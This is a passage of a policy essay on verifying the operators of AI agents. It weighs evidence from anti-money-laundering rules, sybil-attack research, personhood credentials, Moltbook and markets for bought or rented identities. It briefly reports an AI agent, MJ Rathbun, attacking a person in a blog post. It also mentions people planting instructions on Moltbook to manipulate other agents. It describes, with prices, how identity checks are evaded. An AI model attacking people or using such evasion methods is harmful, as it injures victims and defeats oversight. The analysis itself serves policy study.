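A bank that follows a standard procedure can also check the wrong person. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) report in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an earlier draft of the bank study, that about a third of the replies requiring identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. The assistant's passport would have met the requirement, leaving the bank with a genuine, properly checked document for someone who did not control the company.

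This failure has had consequences outside experiments. In a book on the shell-company research, Findley and colleagues describe how a New Zealand court convicted a woman named Lu Zhang on 74 counts of giving a false address. The court soon released her because she clearly knew nothing of any other crimes. The case involved GT Group, which had also formed shell companies that laundered money for a Mexican drug cartel.

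### What makes firms pay attention

A third experiment by the same researchers suggests that publicity can change firms' behaviour when the law stays the same. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) wrote to formation firms under the names of six Russian officials, changing only the middle initial. The officials were sanctioned under the Magnitsky laws, which bar firms in the United States, the European Union and several other places from doing business with them. Every result on the first page of a Google search for each name mentioned the scandal or the sanctions.

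Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, using a sanctioned name made almost no difference. In countries with Magnitsky laws, 4.2% of emails from sanctioned names led to an offer without ID, against 4.1% of emails from ordinary names. In May 2022 the figures were 3.3% and 7.4%. Sanctioned names were now less than half as likely to get such an offer, but mostly because offers to ordinary names had risen. Firms in countries without Magnitsky laws also became more reluctant to answer sanctioned names, so the laws cannot have been the only cause.

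*Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (UT Austin News, 2023) reports that a sanctioned official needed 14 emails on average to get an anonymous company in 2020 and about twice as many by mid-2022. That is an improvement, but sending that many emails still takes less than an afternoon. The increase came from firms ignoring emails from sanctioned names. When firms did reply, they did not ask for more proof of identity. In the terms used earlier, this is exclusion, and it depended on names that anyone could recognise, which most people who misuse AI agents do not have.

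### How much criminal money the rules catch

Critics of the whole anti-money-laundering regime usually point to how little money it recovers. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) concludes that it has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's calculation that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

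Such estimates rely on older UN figures. The UN estimated that criminals laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of world output, and that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of illicit flows (UN News, 2011). OCCRP's *Criminals may have laundered almost 3% of global GDP* puts the seized share at about 0.2%.

Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive, so the difference between 0.1% and 0.2% means little. *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, a study of official evaluations, finds no credible estimates of the total amount laundered, either globally or for single countries. Even if the estimates were quite far off, the rate would stay low. If criminals generated only a fifth of the $3 trillion, the authorities would be catching 0.5%. More recent work has not overturned this conclusion, and the Basel Institute on Governance still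 described confiscation rates as very low in 2025.

The better objection is that seizures are the wrong measure of whether the rules work. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the rules work largely by forcing criminals into costly detours. These detours raise c, the cost of access in the formula for an operator's choice, which can discourage crime even when nothing is seized. If criminals had to give up a tenth of $3 trillion to get it past the banks, they would lose $300 billion, a hundred times what the authorities seize. That tenth is only an illustration, though, and some of what one criminal loses is income for another who launders the money.

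A direct test of deterrence is whether the crimes that produce the money become rarer. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) found that FATF's assessments of countries increased detected money-laundering cases by 31% but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud. The objection that counting seizures misses deterred crime is sound in principle, but this study found no sign of such deterrence.

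Records can still help after a crime. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025) summarises a review which found that reports of suspicious transactions frequently support US investigations of drug traffickers and people smugglers by adding details or corroborating other evidence. This kind of help would have been useful to Shambaugh, but it is different from preventing the attack, and it requires an investigator who will use the record.

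### Where the money went when secrecy ended

Displacement is easier to see in tax evasion than in laundering, because banks report how much foreigners hold in each country. In 2009, under pressure from the G20 group of large economies, tax havens signed hundreds of treaties promising to share bank information with other governments on request. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) compared deposits before and after. A treaty between a haven and another country reduced the deposits that the country's residents held in the haven by about 11%. But evaders mostly moved the money to havens that had no treaty with their home country, with little sign that they brought it home. As a result, the havens that had signed the fewest treaties gained deposits.

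The Common Reporting Standard, which countries began to adopt in the mid-2010s, closed many of these gaps. More than 100 jurisdictions now send each other account information automatically, so a tax authority no longer has to suspect someone before it can get their information. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that the standard reduced deposits in offshore centres by 11.5%. It also found signs that money was moving to the United States, which had not joined.

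The standard covered bank accounts but not houses, and some of the money moved into property. *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2022) studied purchases of English property through companies in tax havens and estimated that 24–27% of the money that left havens because of the standard was displaced into real estate. The other three-quarters shouldn't be treated as a success, since owners may have declared it, spent it or put it into something else that nobody reported.

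Owners could also make offshore money legal by declaring it, without moving it. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (2023) estimates that households still hold wealth worth about 10% of world output offshore, much as they did a decade earlier, but that only about a quarter of it now escapes tax, whereas most of it did before. If these estimates are roughly right, the fall in evasion came far more from owners declaring their money than from moving it. The contrast with the 2009 treaties, which were a patchwork of promises, suggests that broad coverage and automatic reporting together made the difference.

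Criminals cannot declare drug money without exposing the crime. Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025) describes a study by Colella, Maskus and Peri of the effects of tighter anti-money-laundering rules in Caribbean havens. Links between the United States and these havens fell, but laundering inside the United States increased. The money went into property and into front companies with few employees and inflated revenues. Colella, Maskus and Peri estimate that this raised the value of US businesses by $14 billion, equivalent to about 10% of the country's annual illegal drug market.

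RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* uses leaked records to identify US counties that had many links to the havens before the 2009 reforms, and compares them with less exposed counties. Offshore links dropped sharply in the exposed counties and stayed low. The design is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but the study has to infer laundering from odd patterns in business data. It also doesn't show what share of the money was displaced, because business value in the United States and links to the Caribbean are different quantities.

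### What this implies for agents

A careless operator of an AI agent resembles the tax evader who can declare an account, because the operator can keep the agent by supervising it better. A fraudster is more like the drug trafficker, who gains nothing by being honest about the business. The evidence from finance therefore supports the earlier expectation that identity checks will reduce casual misuse more than organised fraud.

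Fraudsters would easily find gaps in identity checks on the people behind AI agents. Governments have had decades to persuade banks and company-formation firms to identify their customers, and someone who keeps looking can still find one that won't. Services for agents are at an earlier stage. An operator could also have an agent apply to fifty services at once, or rent a verified account.

Rules for AI agents have one advantage over the rules for company-formation firms, because there are thousands of those firms around the world but only a handful of suppliers of the most capable closed models. A regulator could supervise those few suppliers closely, much as Jersey supervises its formation firms. The platforms on which agents act are far more numerous, and a rule that relied on all of them would be more like the rule that formation firms so often ignored.

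Most proposals would have private companies check their own paying customers. Experience in finance suggests that treating these checks as a routine is as much a danger as greed. A company may collect a passport from the employee who fills in the form, even if somebody else directs the agent. It may also collect the same document from a hobbyist and from a customer with obvious signs of fraud, and count both as verified.

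Regulators could also cheaply test whether checks are done by copying the shell-company experiments. They could send companies that host or supply agents test customers, some with no documents and some with a document belonging to a person who plainly isn't in charge, and publish how many got through. Few of the rules described so far include such a test. Without one, a company's count of verified operators shows only how many people completed a form, which is roughly what the British register of owners showed.

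## One credential per person: limiting how many identities an operator can hold

The second premise is that additional identities are hard to get. An operator can get one by inventing it or by using somebody else's. Computer scientists have studied invented identities for decades as the "sybil attack", in which one actor poses as many by controlling multiple accounts.

### Why a service cannot count people on its own

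Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proved that without a trusted authority, one actor can always present several identities except under unrealistic conditions. The paper models a network of computers whose only information about each other comes from messages. To determine whether two correspondents are different, a computer can test them itself or rely on reports from other computers.

The test has to be something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. But participants differ in computing power. If the test is easy enough for the weakest honest participant, an attacker with a thousand times that participant's computing power can pass as a thousand participants. The tests must also take place at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass any number of them, one after another, on the same hardware.

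A vouching system might require ten existing members to vouch for each newcomer. An attacker who gets ten false identities through the test could then use them to vouch for any number of others.

A safe system would need participants with nearly identical resources, tests that everyone takes at once, and more vouchers per newcomer than there are dishonest participants. Douceur concludes that large systems cannot meet these conditions. Some large systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it, for example by treating each internet address as a separate participant. That works only while the body that allocates addresses keeps them scarce.

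Even an explicit authority solves the problem only if it gives each person only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this.

### What free names do to reputation

People who can freely replace their name have little reason to protect its reputation. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled this with a simple game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up the past play under each name, and in each round newcomers replace some of the players.

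When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so cheating isn't worthwhile. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can take the 2 points and return as a newcomer. The other players then have to treat newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive, which Friedman and Resnick compare to paying dues. When a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to cancel out the gain from cheating and changing names.

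Honest newcomers suffer too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If α is the share of players who leave each round, the community loses α / (2 - α) of the benefit of full cooperation. That is about 5% when a tenth of players leave and 14% when a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. The loss grows with turnover, so services full of short-lived agents could lose more.

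A fee for each new name that is high enough to deter a rich cheat will also keep out poorer people who would have behaved well. Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which a trusted intermediary gives each person one free lifetime pseudonym for each "arena", such as a group of related support forums. People could still use ordinary, replaceable names, but others would have good reason to distrust anyone who did.

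The intermediary doesn't have to know who holds which pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick explain this with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A person writes their chosen pseudonym in a letter, seals it in the envelope, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The person now has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Encryption can do the same electronically. The intermediary could still make a good guess at who holds a pseudonym by watching which new one appears just after a request, so holders should wait a random time before using theirs.

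In the formula for an operator's choice, the penalty F includes the loss of an account. That loss is close to zero if the operator can freely open another account under a new name. If each person gets only one pseudonym for life, a banned operator loses everything they would have gained from using the service in future, so a service can deter some misuse even if it never learns anyone's real name.

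### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, develop this idea for an internet on which AI systems can pass as people. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, which need not reveal who they are. It relies on two things that Adler and colleagues say AI systems cannot do: pass as a person offline and break advanced encryption. A credential might work as follows:

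1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government agency, and passes a check with an offline part, such as appearing in person or presenting a physical document.
2. The issuer confirms that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then issues one, which the person stores on their own device.
3. When the person signs up to a service, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. The service knows the person only by a pseudonym that they use nowhere else.
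4. If the person tries to sign up again with the same credential, the service can detect the repetition and refuse. It can also keep a ban in force or limit how much each credential holder does.

The limit is one credential per person from each issuer. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that people can choose one they trust. But if a service accepts five issuers and treats their credentials separately, one person could hold five accounts there. Five accounts would make little difference to a spammer who needs thousands, but they could decide a close vote.

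An issuer also has to recognise people it has already served. A government can look up a tax number, but World has no such register, so it uses the iris. A device called the Orb scans a person's eyes, and software converts the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of people already enrolled. A close enough match means the person already has a World ID. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) note in *Compressed to 0* that the Orb has heat and depth sensors to detect fakes, but that World, in its own technical paper, expects determined attackers to fool or compromise some devices.

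This comparison becomes harder as a network grows, because each newcomer has to look different from everyone already enrolled. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every billion comparisons. It would mistake about 0.3% of newcomers for existing members with 3 million people enrolled, and about 63% with a billion enrolled. Requiring a closer match would reduce these errors but let more people enrol twice.

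### Idena: distinct people under a few controllers

Ohlhaver and colleagues studied Idena, a blockchain that came close to ensuring that each account belonged to a different person. Launched in August 2019 with no central authority, it aimed to give each person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all its members took the same test at the same time, with two minutes to solve six picture puzzles.

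This design came close to meeting Douceur's conditions, because the tests were simultaneous and people differ much less in attention than computers do in computing power. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotal evidence, that an unusually quick person could keep two accounts, or very rarely three. Bots failed the puzzles throughout the study period, which ended in May 2022. Similar puzzles would be a poor defence now, and Adler and colleagues considered such tests inadequate against sophisticated AI in 2024.

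Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts. It locked up a fifth of each account's earnings, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money by closing the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take it after the sale.

Some operators responded by hiring people instead of buying their accounts. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take the tests for payment in local currency. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts. The participants proved they were human, while the operator held their keys and collected the rewards. Some operators distributed altered software that hid the keys from the participants.

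The rewards were typically worth $2 to $14 per account per round, and each round took half an hour or less. Ohlhaver and colleagues put median wages at about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay local wages and still make a profit.

In March 2021 Idena allowed members to assign their accounts openly to a pool, which made the larger groups visible. By May 2022 control of the network looked like this (the rows overlap, since the controllers' pools are among the large pools):

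| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts run individually | 27% | 18% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| 23 controllers of the biggest pools | at least 40% | about 48% |
| The top 3 of those controllers | about 19% | about 24% |

Accounts in the same pool acted simultaneously or one after another and sent their earnings to a single wallet, which is strong evidence that the controllers held other people's keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that most participants did not understand what they had given up, partly because they found almost no complaints or legal disputes, but this is less certain. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens. Control was concentrated whether or not the participants understood, and the 40% figure leaves out 84 smaller pools that may have worked the same way.

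Idena's tests correctly found a different human behind almost every account, but many of those humans had handed control to the same few operators, so limiting each person to one account did not ensure independent control. Counting controllers instead of people helped. Each operator's pool of accounts got a single vote, which gave individually run accounts about 89% of the votes with only 27% of the accounts. This worked because operators had a reason to declare their pools, since doing so saved them from running separate software for every account, but a spammer would have no such reason.

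Every verified Idena account earned money, which also made hiring people unusually attractive. A service that pays nothing for verification should attract fewer hired participants, though some people have reportedly sold World IDs outright.

### Setting a cap for people with many agents

One account per person may suit a discussion forum, but someone may have good reasons to run many agents, such as one for email, another for comparing prices and a dozen for testing software. A one-per-person credential therefore needs a cap on either the number of agents or what they do. The choice makes a large difference, as the early weeks of Moltbook show.

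Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Wiz, a security firm, found the site's database exposed. Its *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Nothing limited how quickly someone could register more.

The ratio is a poor guide to the typical owner. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Wiz's Gal Nagli said he had told his own agent to register a million users. If the 1.5 million includes those, the other owners averaged about 29 agents each. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) also found that only about 185,000 agents, or 12% of those registered, posted or commented. That is roughly 11 per owner if the number of owners stayed the same.

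In *The Moltbook Illusion*, however, Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in his initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart, which Li takes as evidence of a single operator. The wording points less clearly to one operator, because the comments were more varied than usual. Li suggests there may have been several operators, or one who deliberately varied the instructions.

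If one person did run all four accounts, a cap of five agents per person would not have affected them, but a cap of 100 comments a day would have. Under that cap, the operator would have needed 1,182 credentials to post the 118,199 comments that Li could date to 5 February. When the four accounts almost stopped posting, other prolific accounts partly replaced them, including one that posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours. A cap on actions would have applied to those accounts too.

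A limit on comments per credential would also apply whether a human or an AI wrote them, so a platform wouldn't have to determine which. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed Moltbook's agent verification to run spam campaigns and to plant instructions meant to manipulate other agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) could not establish which accounts acted on their own, because the site didn't verify it.

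Choosing the limit is difficult because one high enough for a business with hundreds of customers may also be high enough for a small spammer. A service could start everyone with a low limit and raise it for those with a good record. This is a mild form of Friedman and Resnick's dues, but with a lifetime credential an honest person would face the low starting limit only once.

Limits also apply separately on each service. An operator allowed 100 messages a day on each of fifty services could send 5,000 a day. To enforce a combined limit, the services would need to know which accounts belong to the same person, and personhood credentials hide that to protect privacy.

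### Which harms depend on numbers

Spam depends heavily on volume because so few people respond. If one message in 10,000 earns a spammer $50, a credential limited to 100 messages a day brings in an average of 50 cents a day. The spammer would lose money if each credential cost more than that per day. A cap can therefore work even if spammers can evade it, as long as another credential costs more than the extra misuse is worth.

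Faking consensus also takes many identities, because one person's opinion has to look like many people's. The service can count each person's vote or rating once, however many agents they send, much as the online shop sold one hat per person. But an operator may need to hire only a few dozen people to sway a small community, far fewer than the hundreds that Idena's operators recruited.

Repeat offenders need a new identity after each ban. If credentials can't be replaced, a fraudster banned from a service can't return to it under a new identity of their own. They can still use the same credential on another service, which will have no record of the ban.

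Other harms need only one agent. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh in a single blog post, which a cap of one agent and one post a day would have allowed. An agent that breaks into a company's systems or persuades one wealthy person to transfer their savings doesn't need a second account either. The operator needs only one credential that the service will accept, which can be someone else's.

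## Bought and rented identities

When operators can buy or rent someone else's credential, the strength of an identity check depends partly on the credential's price. A check that anyone can pass for ten cents keeps out very few people. Outsiders can often see these prices because many sellers advertise openly.

An operator's expected cost of staying on a verified service is c + pF, the cost of access plus the expected penalty. Buying an identity adds the seller's price to c but lowers p, because the name on file leads to someone else. In the earlier example, the operator's expected cost was 35 to stay under their own name and 30 to move. If another person's account costs 20 and leaves a 1% chance of the 300 penalty, staying costs 20 + 3 = 23, so the misuse stays on the verified service under that person's name. Doubling the penalty would raise this cost only to 26, so cheap identities limit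 how much any penalty can deter.

### What a phone verification costs

Most online services verify new users by texting a code to a phone number rather than asking for a passport. They assume that a real person holds the phone, but vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a daily record of what these verifications cost in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

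The researchers identified 17 vendors and kept the ten with the most web traffic, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. They calculate the index from four vendors at a time and hold the others in reserve. These are some of the average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the number | Average price | Platform | Average price |
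|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

Prices within a country also vary widely by platform. A US number cost about $3 for use on WhatsApp and 8 cents for use on X, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, thinks stricter vetting by WhatsApp may explain the difference. If so, a platform can make fake accounts much more expensive without a change in the law.

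The prices are low partly because one SIM card can be used to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost from the popular platforms and sell the remaining verifications for very little. If a new service for AI agents relied on phone numbers, vendors could verify accounts on it with SIM cards they had already paid for.

A working account can cost more than the listed price, though, because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If buyers have to pay for failures, a ten-cent verification costs about 48 cents at the first success rate and 11 cents at the second. Platforms now reject many of the cheapest phone numbers, which aren't backed by a physical SIM card.

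The index also doesn't show what buyers do with the accounts. One of the four vendors, SMSPVA, told Reuters that it operates legally and that its customers include software testers and people protecting their personal data.

Price rises before elections suggest that some other customers want to influence voters. The researchers looked at eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but found no link on Facebook or Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp show an account's phone number, so anyone trying to influence voters needs a local one, while a Facebook account from any country will do. This fits the pattern, but it is an inference from prices. At the average WhatsApp price, a 15% rise adds only about $150 to the cost of a thousand accounts.

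### Expensive SIM cards or photo-ID rules

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to both the cost of SIM cards and photo-ID rules. Because both countries have expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules, their prices can't show which matters more. If it is mainly the cost of the card, a service could get much of the same protection by charging a fee without asking for anyone's name.

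A country that changed its identity checks but not its SIM prices would be a better test. Verifications using Indonesian numbers cost 10 cents or less during the study. *The New Era of SIM Registration*, published by IrisGuard, which sells iris recognition, describes an Indonesian plan to make biometric registration mandatory for new mobile customers from July 2026. If verifications then became more expensive while SIM cards did not, that would suggest the identity check was the cause. No such comparison appears to exist yet.

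In September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers. However, vendors in Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries, so such a ban only affects buyers who need a Russian number. Likewise, if a service for agents accepts identity documents from every country, a buyer can pass its check with whichever document is cheapest.

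There is less evidence on whether SIM registration reduces crime. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) found no empirical evidence that it does so directly. GSMA has an interest in the question because it represents mobile operators, which have to carry out registration. GSMA also warned that registration might create an underground market in stolen and fraudulently registered cards.

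A SIM registration law in the Philippines was supposed to reduce text-message scams. By September 2023 users had registered almost 119 million SIM cards in a country of 110 million people, but police had found 28,000 registered cards in a single raid, according to Global Voices' *Why do Bart Simpson and Monkey D. Luffy have registered SIM cards* (2023). As the title suggests, some cards were registered under the names of fictional characters.

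The trade was still going on two years later. Philippine police arrested 608 people for cybercrimes between December 2024 and June 2025, and The Star's *Watchdog renews push to limit SIM registration in Philippines to fight scams* (2025) lists the sale of pre-registered cards among the offences. None of these figures shows how many scams there would have been without the law.

Singapore's figures are more informative. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that scams that began with a text message fell by 65% between 2024 and 2025, and those that began with a phone call fell by 19%. The ministry takes this as a sign that its measures against SIM card misuse have worked. But scams of all kinds fell by 27.6% over the same period, from 51,501 to 37,308 (Malay Mail, 2026). The share of scams that began with a call therefore rose by about 12%, while the share that began with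 a text message roughly halved.

The text-message result is impressive but hard to credit to identity rules in particular. The authorities also disrupted more than 105,000 phone lines linked to scams in 2025. Two of Singapore's toughest rules came too late to explain the fall. Caning for people who supply SIM cards to scammers began on 30 December 2025, and a limit of ten postpaid SIM cards per person began in February 2026.

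Britain has instead banned SIM farms, devices that can use five or more SIM cards to send texts or make calls in large numbers. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the ban, part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, received Royal Assent in April and was in force by early November. In *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026), a National Crime Agency official says the devices let criminals create huge numbers of fake accounts with little effort. It is too early to see an effect on prices, but researchers can use the British average of 10 cents as a baseline.

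In October 2025, police in Austria, Estonia and Latvia, working with European agencies, arrested seven people and seized 40,000 active SIM cards from a network that supplied phone numbers. Customers had used the numbers to open almost 50 million fake accounts, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. That is about 1,250 accounts per seized card, although the network had probably already discarded many other cards. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports losses of several million euros and more than 3,000 victims.

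The numbers on offer nominally belonged to people from more than 80 countries. Anyone who looked one up might have found a registered name, but probably not the name of the person using the account.

### What a finished account costs

Phone verification is only one part of creating an account, and complete accounts cost much more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) surveyed shops that sell them. One shop asked $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one, compared with an average of 10 cents for the phone verification alone. Another asked $30 to $70 for accounts with Amazon's cloud-computing service. One shop offered accounts on AI services such as ChatGPT and Grok, and another offered TikTok accounts that had already passed a real-name check.

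These are asking prices, and some of the shops may take the money and deliver nothing, but the premium for older accounts is still informative. When a service makes newcomers earn trust over time, which Friedman and Resnick call paying "dues", it also makes old accounts more valuable to buyers. DomainTools suspects that many accounts with long, respectable histories are stolen, so the premium may partly reward theft.

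### Renting from a willing person

Unlike someone who sells an invented account and can then disappear, a person who rents out their own verified account remains legally connected to it and may have to help the renter if the service checks their identity again. Food delivery is a good example of this trade because delivery companies have to know who their couriers are, and people who aren't allowed to work have a strong reason to use someone else's account.

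Renting a delivery rider's account in Britain costs far more than a phone verification. An undercover reporter for the BBC's *Children working as riders for food delivery apps* posed as a 16-year-old and was offered an Uber Eats account for £70 a week. The Independent's *Channel migrants working as delivery drivers within hours of arriving* cites a newspaper investigation that found rents as low as £40 a week. At these rates, a year's rent is about £2,100 to £3,600.

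These rents depend on what the account is worth to the renter as well as on how hard the check is to pass. A courier can earn hundreds of pounds a week with the account, and the owner can charge accordingly. An account for running an agent may be worth much less to a hobbyist and much more to a fraudster. The rent also has to compensate the owner for the risk of losing the account or being prosecuted.

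It is unclear how many people would lend their identity. *I'm always delivering food while hungry*, an article in The Conversation, reports on interviews conducted in 2021 and 2022 with 25 legitimate account holders in one English city. Three of them rented out their accounts. The sample is small and may not be typical, but even a small share of willing users would be a problem for a large service. If 1% of a million verified users were willing, they could supply 10,000 identities.

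Companies have responded by checking couriers' faces while they work, as well as when they sign up. According to the Home Office's *New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working*, real-time checks of identity and right to work have led to the removal of thousands of couriers, but abuse continues. NotLtd's *Deliveroo sacks over 100 riders in crackdown on illegal workers* reports that Deliveroo told members of parliament it had removed 105 riders for illegal account sharing since April 2024. It isn't clear how the two figures relate, and neither shows how many rented accounts remain.

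One of the undocumented couriers in the interview study constantly looked for new accounts in case his current ones stopped working. Losing an account would cost him money and interrupt his work, but not end it.

Prosecutors in Singapore are also pursuing people who lend accounts. In *5 charged over offences involving illegal food delivery work*, Tan (2026) reports that five men were charged in November 2026, including three Singaporeans accused of giving others access to accounts. One man, whose work pass was for carpentry, allegedly made 2,321 deliveries on a single borrowed account in about five months. Lenders face the same maximum penalties as the people who work illegally, a fine of S$20,000 and two years in jail. The cases have not yet reached a verdict.

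Lenders are easier to deter than the people who use their accounts, because the service has the lender's real name. A verified-operator requirement could deter lenders by making them liable for what agents do under their identities. That should raise the price of renting an identity, at least where lenders understand the risk and live within reach of the law. But a harsh rule would also catch people with no criminal purpose. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023), an interview study in Kenya and Tanzania, includes a participant who had lost their ID and couldn't register a SIM card with a photocopy. Several participants thought registration could push such people into using cards in other people's names.

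### Accounts on AI services

AI companies have found similar trading in accounts on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of roughly 670 per account. The aim was distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

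The companies gained access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, so a ban added little more than the price of another account.

Anthropic identified the companies without relying on the names on the accounts. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through data attached to their requests, and matched similar data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its post gives more conclusions than evidence. But if Anthropic is right, activity on the accounts revealed more about who was using them than the sign-up records did.

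Most customers of these resellers probably have more ordinary aims. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market that serves students, professors, hobbyists and professional developers. The restriction excludes these people because of where they are, whatever they intend to do. Their spending keeps the resellers in business, and someone who wants to use an agent for fraud can buy from them too. A rule that shuts out many harmless users can therefore make it easier for people who intend misuse to get access.

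Qian reports that resale continued after Anthropic's ID checks began in April 2026. No figures seem to exist for resale volume or prices before and after that date, so we can't tell whether the checks reduced resale. Anthropic checks only some users, so continued resale doesn't show that the checks fail when they are applied.

The resale price is also a poor measure of how strong the checks are. Resellers often charge about 10% of the official price, but Qian explains that they may make money in other ways, such as selling their customers' data or secretly supplying a weaker model. In an audit of 17 resale services, access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% through the official service. In the formula, this loss of quality is part of d, the share of the gain lost by moving, though a buyer may not notice it. The difference in price between Claude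 accounts that have passed the ID check and otherwise similar accounts that haven't would be a better measure.

Qian reports that iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya, made for the network now called World, sold for under $30, which gives a rough price for one strong credential. The scans could still prove that each credential belonged to a distinct person, but that person was not the buyer. Thirty dollars is about 42 hours' pay at the median wage Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated for Idena's participants in Indonesia.

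This is a problem for any credential open to the whole world, because the price will tend towards whatever the poorest holders will accept. Limiting each person to one credential restricts supply, since nobody can sell a second. But the seller may permanently lose their own access and, as Qian warns of identity resale more generally, may be blamed for what the buyer does.

### Pricing a fleet of 10,000 agents

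In a hypothetical example, an operator wants to run 10,000 agents on a service that requires either phone verification, which costs $0.10, or a verified identity, which the operator can rent for $30.

| Requirement | Identities needed | Total cost | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, one agent each | 10,000 | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| Verified identity, one agent each | 10,000 | $300,000 | $30 |
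| Verified identity, up to 50 agents each | 200 | $6,000 | $0.60 |

Whether spam is profitable depends on how long an identity lasts before the service bans it. The spammer in the previous section, limited to 100 messages a day, earned an average of 50 cents a day. If that limit applies to each agent, a phone-verified agent earns back its price in about five hours. A $30 identity with one agent takes 60 days, so the service has two months to ban it before the spammer makes a profit. With 50 agents on the identity, the service has little more than a day. If the limit applies to the whole identity instead, earning back the $30 takes 60 days however many agents share the identity.

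Influence campaigns can work with fewer agents and don't need to make money. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 automated accounts on X that used AI to hold conversations. Verifying those accounts at 10 cents each would cost $114. Renting one identity per account would cost $34,200, which would stop most individuals but probably not a government. If each identity could support 50 agents, the campaign would need only 23 identities, which would cost $690 to rent.

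People could afford any of these prices for higher-value misuse. A fraudster who steals $5,000 from one victim could pay for 166 identities at $30 each. At the same price, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's case would have cost $720,000, or about 4.5 cents per exchange, which an AI company could easily afford.

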